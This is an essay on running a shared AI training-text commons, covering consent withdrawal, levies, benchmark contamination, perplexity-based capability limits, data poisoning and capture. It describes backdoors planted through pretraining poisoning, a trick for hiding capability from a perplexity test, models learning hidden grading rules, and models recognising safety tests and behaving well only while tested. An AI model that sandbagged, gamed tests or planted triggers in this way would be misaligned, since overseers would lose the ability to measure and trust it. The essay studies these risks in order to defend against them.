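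### Why old copies survive a withdrawal

An author who withdraws consent can prevent some future uses but can't undo past ones. For example, the Common Pile trained one of its comparison models on the Pile in 2025, after the Pile had gone offline. The law may not help, since Creative Commons licences can't be revoked for people who already have the work. That is one reason to record the date of each licence.

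When a document is withdrawn, the steward can delete its text from existing snapshots but keep its hash. This leaves the root of each snapshot's hash tree unchanged, so the proofs for every other document still work. The next snapshot leaves out both the text and the hash.

The steward then has to reach everyone who downloaded the old snapshot, which is impossible with an open download like the Common Pile. Users of Harvard's Institutional Books, a collection of almost a million public-domain books, have to leave their contact details and agree not to pass the collection on. If Harvard needs to withdraw a book, it knows whom to ask to delete their copies, but it can't see whether they do.

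Retraining a large model for each removal request would be far too expensive. A commons could realistically promise authors that it will drop their work from the next snapshot, and that members will leave it out of every training run that starts more than, say, 30 days after the request. It should tell them plainly that models already trained will stay as they are.

### Paying authors collectively

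Permission would be easier to get if authors were paid, but individual deals can't cover a web crawl, which contains material from millions of copyright holders even excluding openly licensed work. The few existing deals are mostly between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (10 November 2026) proposes a collective payment instead.

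Any company that sells access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of its revenue from those sales into one fund, wherever it had trained the models. In return, authors could no longer opt out of training on publicly available content. Text behind a paywall or another access control would stay outside the scheme, and its owners could license it as they do now. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt until somebody sold access to such a model.

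Most of the fund would go to creators and rights holders through the societies that already collect royalties, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future consulted Mistral, whose chief executive had called for a revenue-based levy in March, according to the Columbia Gorge News. The proposal leaves several questions open, including the size of the shares and where to draw the line for open models.

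The obvious objection is that authors would lose the right to refuse AI training on their work. A blogger who wanted people to read her posts freely, but didn't want AI companies to train on them, would have to put them behind an access control. That fits poorly with Open Future's earlier principle of respecting authors' choices. GESAC had already told the Commission in June that it opposed any new or wider exceptions to copyright and wanted licensing instead.

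Germany's government would let authors keep the right to opt out of AI training. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government's paper of 27 November proposes payment when AI output competes directly with human work. Authors who allow training would receive collective royalties, and those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. The government's paper does not settle what counts as direct competition. On 3 December, *UE / Droit d'auteur* (Satellifacts, 2026) reported that thirteen European countries, led by Germany, had called for a change in EU copyright rules to make AI companies pay creators.

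Others object to paying for everything. Fagan (2026) argues that the law should step in only if the content is valuable for training, its owners would otherwise withdraw it, and voluntary bargaining fails. Much of a web crawl would not meet these conditions, since most people who write online would keep writing without payment. Creative Commons would accept a levy to support open information but would not give rights holders a claim to payment. India's government proposed a mandatory payment linked to revenue in December 2025. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises the proposal because the money would go only to registered rights holders, with nothing for projects such as Wikipedia.

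For safety, the main attraction of Open Future's scheme is that a developer's payment would not depend on which public documents it had used. Under a 2% levy, a company with €2 billion in EU sales would owe €40 million whether it had trained on ten million copyrighted pages or ten billion. It would therefore risk less by publishing its sources, at least in Europe, and might accept audits more readily. The same feature would weaken the incentive to use openly licensed text, since a developer that trained only on such text would pay just as much. A text commons might also qualify for the share of the levy set aside for open knowledge projects, and could use that money to pay for its records without relying on members' dues.

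## Keeping test questions out of the training data

People who design tests also need to know what is in a corpus, because scores are misleading when the training data contains the test questions, a problem called contamination. A steward could keep tests out of a shared corpus more reliably than developers can on their own, although questions also reach models from sources outside any such corpus.

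### How contamination inflates scores

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways test questions get into training data. Crawlers copy the test's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Post-training datasets include similar exercises, and some developers add the questions on purpose.

Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a test's questions, and 30% of the questions, of average difficulty, were in its training data. If it answers all the leaked ones correctly, its score is

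0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 60% = 72%

Developers can't spot the extra 12 points by watching the training run. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, loss falls and test accuracy rises, just as they would if the model had really improved.

On a test of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. This could make a good hazard filter look useless, or lead auditors to suspect that a member had put removed documents back. Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is on a test of behaviour, such as whether it lies to its users, because the model may have learned the expected answers.

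Papers and blog posts describe how safety tests work. A model trained on them may recognise a test even if it hasn't seen the exact questions, and behave well only while the test lasts. Models already show some awareness of programming tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one task, which includes "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

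Removing descriptions of safety tests from a corpus would help only partly, because a capable model can also guess that it is being tested when a situation seems artificial. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to keep increasing as models improve, according to a passage in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026).

### Five ways to keep tests and training apart

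The method that needs the least computation is to search the corpus for word sequences from the test. A program might remove every document that shares a run of at least 13 words with a question. For example, if the test included the question "A baker makes 48 rolls before dawn and sells 29 of them by noon. How many rolls are left?", the program would remove any document containing "A baker makes 48 rolls before dawn and sells 29 of them by".

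| Document | Longest shared run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheet: "4. A baker makes 48 rolls before dawn and sells 29 of them by noon. How many rolls are left? Answer: 19." | 19 words | Removed |
| Forum post: "By midday the bakery had sold 29 of the 48 bread rolls it baked overnight, so 19 remained." | 2 words | Kept |

The forum post gives away the answer too. A two-word threshold would catch it, but would also remove most of the web.

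A **marker string** is a long random code that a test's designers put in every file of the test, so that developers can search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. OpenAI recommends that developers strictly exclude marked files and that designers protect their files with passwords. Outsiders can also use markers to check whether a model trained on the test, since a model that can reproduce the code has almost certainly trained on a file containing it. But searching for the code won't find questions that were copied without it, such as one a teacher puts in a worksheet.

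To **search for paraphrases**, a program converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares two embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is close to 1 for passages that mean nearly the same thing. The forum post would score high, but so would many harmless subtraction problems, so a person or a second model has to judge the close matches. This search takes much more computing power than word matching because a model has to process the whole corpus. There is also no clear line between a paraphrased question and an ordinary lesson, and a developer who removed every subtraction problem would make its model bad at subtraction.

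Test designers can avoid searching the training data for their questions by **writing them after the data was collected**. A shared corpus suits this method because each snapshot has a fixed date that everyone knows. Still, new questions often resemble old ones, and they may end up in the next snapshot once people discuss them online.

**Sealed tests**, whose questions the designers never publish, can stay useful longer than published ones. OpenAI has domain experts privately write the tasks for its GDPval test, an approach it describes as resource-intensive. But secrecy can hide mistakes in the questions. In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch from SWE-bench Verified to another programming test, SWE-Bench Pro. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. OpenAI found the faults by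 reading the tasks, which outsiders can't do with a sealed test. A steward would therefore need independent reviewers who could see the questions.

### How much contamination changes scores

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaked test questions in four public models that had been through pretraining only. The researchers gave the models questions from 20 tests, along with a few solved examples, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score, marking every leaked question as wrong.

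| Pretrained model | Share of HumanEval, a programming test, that it recited | Average score on all tests | Average after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had also reproduced 80% of a school mathematics test, 35% of a test of graduate-level science, and a misspelling of "example" from HumanEval.

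The adjustment can underestimate a model's ability, because it assumes that the model would have failed every question it recited. The model in the earlier example, which can really solve 60% of the questions, would get an adjusted score of 42%. But the method also misses any question that a model has learned but doesn't recite word for word. The adjusted scores are therefore poor estimates of ability, though the recitations are strong evidence that the tests were in the training data.

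*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), a broader study of 47 public models, suggests that ERNIE is an unusual case. The researchers calibrated their method on 74 other models that had received further training on test questions, paraphrases of them or, as a control, legitimate practice examples. Contamination raised the public models' scores by similar amounts, so their ranking rarely changed. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but inflation still matters for a safety rule that depends on whether a model reaches a fixed score.

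Even a small amount of leaked test text can distort a model's results. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models of up to 344 million parameters that were pretrained on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test. One copy was enough to push the loss on that test below the estimated minimum for clean data. The paper also cites an experiment with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which leaked translations inflated scores more for the larger model and for languages with little training text.

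Leaks in post-training have a large effect too. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small Alibaba model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six tests. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. On one mathematics test, the model trained on leaked questions scored 44.5%, while a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%.

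Training on test questions seems to raise scores only so far. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models, some of which were deliberately trained on mixtures with up to 75% test data. These models matched the scores of leading models but did not greatly exceed them. A developer could therefore cheat and still get a believable score, which would attract less suspicion than a perfect one.

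Contamination also affects the leading companies' models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original programmer's fix, or details of the task's wording, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task after seeing only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected.

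### What a steward could do

A developer can't search its own data for sealed questions, because it would have to see them first. A steward could hold the questions for their designers, search each snapshot before release, and report any matches only to the designers.

The steward would then have to delete the matching page or replace the question. Deleting pages can reveal what they contained, as with hazardous text, because a member with its own crawl could see which pages were missing and perhaps work out the sealed questions. Replacing the question is safer because it leaves no trace in the corpus. For tests that are already public, the steward could delete the pages once for everyone and publish a report of what it removed.

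SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from popular open-source software, so deleting copies of the test would not have solved its contamination problem. For one task, GPT-5.2 had learned from the software's release notes about a feature that the task description didn't mention. Programmers want models to have this information, so the release notes belong in the corpus. The steward would do better to commission new questions from experts.

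The steward could also keep sealed variants of public tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals but 62.5% of the variants, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some variants may be harder than the originals, so a drop by itself is weak evidence that a model trained on the test. But if one member's model dropped much further than the others, auditors would have a reason to look at its training data.

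A developer that hosts its own model during a sealed test can record every question. The steward could prevent this by running the model on its own computers, but few companies would hand over their most valuable weights. A locked-down machine on the developer's premises is a possible compromise. Otherwise the steward would have to assume that each question can be used only once, which would make the tests expensive.

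### Routes around a clean corpus

Cleaning the shared corpus doesn't remove test questions from members' private text. The steward could send members fingerprints of the word sequences in its sealed questions, which would reveal a question only to a member that already had it. Members could then delete the matching text, but a dishonest member would learn which passages to train on more. An outside auditor should therefore run the search, though it would still miss paraphrases.

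Synthetic text makes it more likely that paraphrased test questions will enter the training data. If a developer asks a model that has trained on test questions to write practice problems, some of the problems may be those same questions reworded, with no web page to trace them to.

Reinforcement-learning tasks also lie outside the corpus, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have learned hidden test rules from them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, who found that in 23.3% of its attempts the model stated rules that appeared only in a test's hidden grading programs. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. K3.1 Pro kept following one of these rules even when a task was edited to contradict it. Both versions share their original pretraining, so the newer one probably picked up the rules in later training.

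The researchers repeated the audit on 63 tasks and found signs of hidden rules in nine of K3.1 Pro's attempts and one of K3's. They also asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the instructions didn't mention any. A model could guess some of these rules from music textbooks, but that wouldn't explain why K3 stated hidden rules so much less often.

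A leak at the steward could spoil every sealed test at once. If nobody noticed, the members' scores would all rise and look like progress. Dividing the tests among several institutions would limit the damage. The steward could also add trap questions whose "correct" answers it had picked at random. On 20 trap questions with four options each, a model that had never seen the answers would get about five right, and its chance of getting 15 or more would be about four in a million. Using different trap questions in each copy would help the steward trace a leak to the copy it came from.

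### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 the leading developers began discussing limits on how capable their models may become before safety methods catch up. To set such limits, they need a common measure of capability. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

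To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text and records the probability p that it gives to each token before seeing it. For N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its loss, also known as log-perplexity, is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

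OpenAI published figures for 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the models' loss on this text had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since February 2026. Outsiders can't check the figures or test other companies' models on the same code. The set is also small, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out.

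Developers also split text into tokens in different ways. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Suppose one model splits a 600-character passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.52. Both have a total loss of 104, even though the second model's average is much lower. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens makes the comparison fair, giving 0.173 for each model.

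A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns in post-training. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers could manipulate it, and a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

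凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether this applies to closed models.

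### Whether a secret text set would prevent gaming

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could "pretty easily" make a shared dataset for testing every leading developer's models. The steward of a commons would be well placed to do this. It could hold back a random part of each newly digitised collection, including letters and manuscripts that have never been online, and ask companies to donate unpublished code. It should prefer text that people wrote, because one model's writing may be unusually easy for another to predict.

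A secret test set would solve the problem of comparison and reduce accidental contamination. It would also stop a developer that wants a low perplexity to impress customers from training on the test text. Under a limit, the developer would instead want a high perplexity. If it knew that the test consisted of, say, Python code, it could leave most Python out of pretraining and add it later. A secret test covering many subjects would prevent this.

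But a developer can also make a model look worse on every text. Suppose the developer mixes the model's predictions equally with random guesses from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. This roughly halves the probability of each correct token, which adds about 0.69 to the loss and doubles the perplexity. At the rate Cotra and colleagues calculated for 2026, that would hide more than four years of progress. The model's first choice for each token would stay the same, and the developer could remove the random guesses after the test.

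Auditors who could inspect the model would easily catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones exist. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. They add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance if a company stops training its models to predict the next token. A jointly held text set would therefore make perplexity harder to game only if members also accepted audits of how they train.

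According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Measuring these requires tasks and graders as well as text, so the steward's sealed tests would be more useful here than its secret text.

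## Keeping one fault from reaching every model

Suppose five developers each build their own corpus, and each corpus has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault that nobody notices before training. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one developer trains on a faulty corpus is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Suppose five developers each train a model on a separate corpus, and each corpus has an independent 2% chance of containing a fault that makes its model faulty. The chance that at least one model is faulty is about 10%, and the chance that all five are is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If the five share one corpus with the same 2% risk, both chances are 2%. The average number of faulty models is 0.1 in either case, but with a shared corpus either all five models are faulty or none are.

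Whether that is bad depends on the fault. If a filter misses instructions for making a weapon, one model that learns them is enough to do harm, so 2% is better than 9.6%. If the fault makes a model give bad medical advice, hospitals can switch to another developer's model, but only if that model doesn't share the fault.

Five developers could also pay for a much better review together than any of them could alone. If that cut the risk to 0.5%, both chances would fall to 0.5%. No review could bring the risk down to 3 in a billion, but that figure flatters today's arrangement, because developers collect text from the same web. Let c be the chance of a fault in the pages they all collect, and p the chance that a developer adds a fault of its own while processing them. Then

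chance that at least one has a fault = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)⁵

chance that all five do = c + (1 − c)p⁵

If c and p are both 1%, each developer still has about a 2% chance of a fault, but the chance that all five have one is about 1%.

| Arrangement | At least one of five models faulty | All five faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate corpora, independent faults | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| Separate corpora, half of the risk from shared pages | 5.9% | 1.0% |
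| One shared corpus, same quality of review | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One shared corpus, better review | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If half of the risk is already shared, a steward would have to cut the total risk from 2% to 1% to make a fault in all five models no more likely than it is now. That seems within reach for developers who pool their review budgets. But the 2% and the even split are made up. If shared pages carried only a tenth of the risk, the steward would have to cut the total from 2% to 0.2%.

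### How much the corpora already share

Open corpora come almost entirely from one web archive, Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. PPC Land counts more than 50 other datasets derived from it. Common Crawl itself says 64% of large language models have trained on its data. The largest companies' own crawlers visit many of the same pages.

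Each developer processes the text with its own extraction and filters, so a faulty filter affects only one developer, though a page with a false claim can end up in every corpus. A commons that pooled only a crawl would therefore add little to the risk that developers already share. Pooling a finished corpus would add much more, because faults in processing would then reach every developer too.

### Planted documents

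Data poisoning takes surprisingly few documents. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published what were then the largest pretraining experiments on it, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training data.

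Adding more clean text to a corpus therefore gives little protection. Filters help mainly by making an attack more work. If a filter catches 99% of planted documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive post-training, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They planted text in 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, put the resulting models through clean post-training, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts containing the more effective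 of two triggers and on 10.5% of prompts containing the other.

The attack worked better on larger models. When Hu and colleagues cut the planted text to 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though they trained only one model at that level. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a milder attack, meant to make models prefer one company's products to another's. Post-training removed more of the effect from larger models. Nobody has published a test on a model close to the size of today's leading ones, so it is unclear which trend would continue.

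Getting text into a corpus is also cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that $60 would have paid for altering 0.01% of either of two popular image datasets, the share that had been enough in the captioning experiment that Chan and colleagues cite. The datasets were lists of links, so the picture behind a link could change after the curators had checked it. Graf and colleagues later simulated an outsider with no access to any developer's systems, and estimated that the outsider could get text into the final corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Standard quality filters removed the planted text only slightly more often than ordinary text of the same kind.

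In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. People have since started trying openly. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI crawlers, because its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers got an AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on current web pages, so that success shows little about pretraining, but it does show that some people are willing to try to corrupt AI systems.

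Today, an attacker who wants to reach every model has to get past each developer's filter, mostly without knowing how it works. With a shared corpus, the attacker would have only one filter to study and more to gain from beating it. But most developers' filters screen for poor writing rather than sabotage, and the steward of a commons could afford staff who look only for sabotage.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

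The best-documented case of one fault reaching many models is LAION-5B, a collection of image links that LAION withdrew in 2023 to remove links to child sexual abuse images. Stable Diffusion and other image generators had been trained on it. The Stanford Internet Observatory counted 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

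LAION had described its filters as rigorous, but David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune (2023) that the dataset's builders seemed to be AI enthusiasts with little experience of the safety measures it needed. Random checks would probably have missed the problem, because fewer than one link in a million was suspect. An auditor checking 300,000 random entries would have had less than a one-in-five chance of finding any. Comparing every entry with child-protection organisations' lists revealed the suspect links.

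The dataset had been public for more than a year and a half by then. Thiel began looking in September 2023, after a tip from another researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in a public dataset. Had the same images been in a private dataset, they might never have been removed. A shared corpus spreads a fault further, but if outsiders can inspect the corpus, more people also have a chance to notice the fault.

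LAION could clean its list but not the models already trained on it. Thiel's report recommended that companies stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safeguards. Eight months later, in August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and described this as a planned retirement of old research models. Anyone who had already downloaded the model or built another model on it could keep using it.

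### Models that make the same mistakes

Training on the same text might also give models the same blind spots, even without an attacker. Models already tend to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models agreed strongly even across companies.

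*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked at forecasts instead. In that 2026 study, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. For n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.78, three models are worth about 1.2. This overstates the problem, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, however they learned to forecast.

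It is also uncertain how much of the similarity comes from training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping data as one possible cause, along with similar post-training and model designs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, attributes much of the similarity to post-training. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models tended to make the same errors on estimation questions, and models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Similar training text could explain that, but so could the questions. None of these studies varied only the training data, so they can't show how much similarity a shared corpus would add.

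Shared mistakes matter for safety because developers use models to check other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, since it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. A monitor trained on the same faulty corpus as the agent it watches might likewise miss the fault.

Diversity among the checkers seems to help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models put their answers together, beyond differences in meaning. When groups of five models voted on test questions, the most varied groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

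Economists and computer scientists call the general problem algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied employers who rank job applicants. If every employer uses the same ranking, an applicant it underrates gets no offers, whereas separate rankings might have given them another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the overall quality of hiring can fall even if the shared ranking is more accurate than each employer's own and nothing unexpected goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, examined whether systems built from shared parts, including training data, fail the same people.

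Later work is less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk in that model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is more useful for a commons, replies that a shared system can do as well as separate systems or better if it combines several independent assessments. In that paper's simulations, the combined system did best, separate systems were close behind, and a single shared ranking did worst. Hiring is very different from pretraining, and an average loss in hiring quality is a poor guide to a rare disaster. But the result suggests that a steward should combine several independent reviews instead of relying on one good one.

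### Who controls the exclusions

A steward could also introduce faults on purpose. A government, company or political faction that gained control of the exclusions could shape what many models know. This is usually called capture, and it would be hard to notice because people who use a model can't see what was left out of its training data.

States already influence models by controlling what people publish, without controlling any steward. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, for text that matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

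They then continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model from Meta, on state-coordinated media. After 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect would probably be weaker if the same documents were scattered through trillions of tokens. But commercial models show a similar pattern. In a blind comparison, nine people rated the models' Chinese answers as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English ones in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models' answers were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, although this is only a correlation.

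Small languages are the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state-media articles and estimates that such media supply up to 17.8% of web text in Uyghur.

A steward that wanted a balanced corpus would be tempted to remove some of this material, and one developer has done so. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose builders blocked known sources of disinformation and removed Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law punishes people who disagree with the state on these topics, so the surviving text doesn't reflect what Russians think. The reasoning is sound, but the choice of topics is political, and a commons would make that choice for every developer.

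Some members would also have to follow government orders about content. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Chinese regulations require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese member might have to ask for exclusions that others could never accept, and American officials might press for different ones. A company might also see a commercial advantage in classifying criticism of its products as hazardous.

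The best protection is a charter that allows binding exclusions only for a few named dangers, such as making pathogens more harmful. An article about a protest would then clearly not qualify for exclusion. State propaganda could stay in the corpus, labeled with its source, and each developer could decide how much of it to use.

Outside readers should also check a random sample of what the steward removes. If one exclusion in 20 were political, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one. The readers should come from several countries and work under the same security rules as the steward's staff. Separate votes for developers, authors and safety experts would make the steward harder to capture, but they can't protect employees whose government orders them to comply. Members therefore need to be able to leave. Ending a departing member's licence for every snapshot is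 a good punishment for cheating, but it would trap honest members with a captured steward. The charter should let departing members keep the older snapshots if the independent panel finds that somebody has taken control of the steward.

### Checking a snapshot before training

Reviewers should work separately and use different methods. If two reviewers each independently miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 10% get through. Two teams that rely on the same language model would probably do even worse. One team could match documents against known lists, another could read samples, and a third could use models from several developers. Each team should include people who know the danger in question. LAION's builders apparently included no such people.

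Adding reviewers also means losing more useful text. If two reviewers with different methods each wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents, and the steward removes everything that either one flags, the commons could lose almost 2% of its harmless documents. That is probably acceptable for suspected sabotage, since few harmless pages are irreplaceable. When reviewers disagree about dual-use science, the document should go to a third expert.

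The steward could also compare each release's trial model with the one from the previous release. This would take little extra work, since the steward would need the trial models anyway to test its filters. The comparison would help catch gross faults, such as a broken extractor that had ruined mathematical formulas, or a sudden large drop in how well the model answers virology questions.

A small trial model is a weak check against deliberate faults. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and never ran the attacker's command on a set of ordinary requests. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong. The more effective trigger worked on only 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, and the behaviour mostly appeared after post-training, so a small model fresh from pretraining would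 be a poor detector. But Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack worked equally well at every size they tested, so a small trial model might reveal some kinds of sabotage if the steward had a good guess about what to look for.

### Signatures, mirrors and delays

If the steward digitally signs the published root of each snapshot's hash tree, members can check that the snapshot came from the steward and that they all received the same one. Several institutions should each hold part of the signing key, because anyone who stole the whole key could sign anything. Signing requires very few resources, but a snapshot that was faulty when signed will still pass the check.

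They also work only if the steward distributes the text itself. Carlini and colleagues checked 3.3 million image links from a dataset first downloaded in 2018. Of these images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Most of the mismatches probably had innocent causes, such as resizing. A developer that insisted on exact matches would have lost two thirds of the dataset.

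Mirrors in several countries would keep the corpus available if one host failed. They are affordable, since the compressed text of Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl takes up less than 6 tebibytes. But mirrors that copy each other automatically also copy faults, as the three synchronised genome databases do. A mirror would be more useful if its staff checked the steward's work before accepting it. They could collect one page in a thousand with their own crawler, about two million pages for a crawl of that size, and look for suspicious differences from the steward's copy. Sorting through the differences would take patience, because many honest pages change from day to day.

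A steward could also leave out most vandalism of Wikipedia by holding its copy for a day and applying the editors' corrections. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The rest of the web has no such editors, so waiting would help less there.

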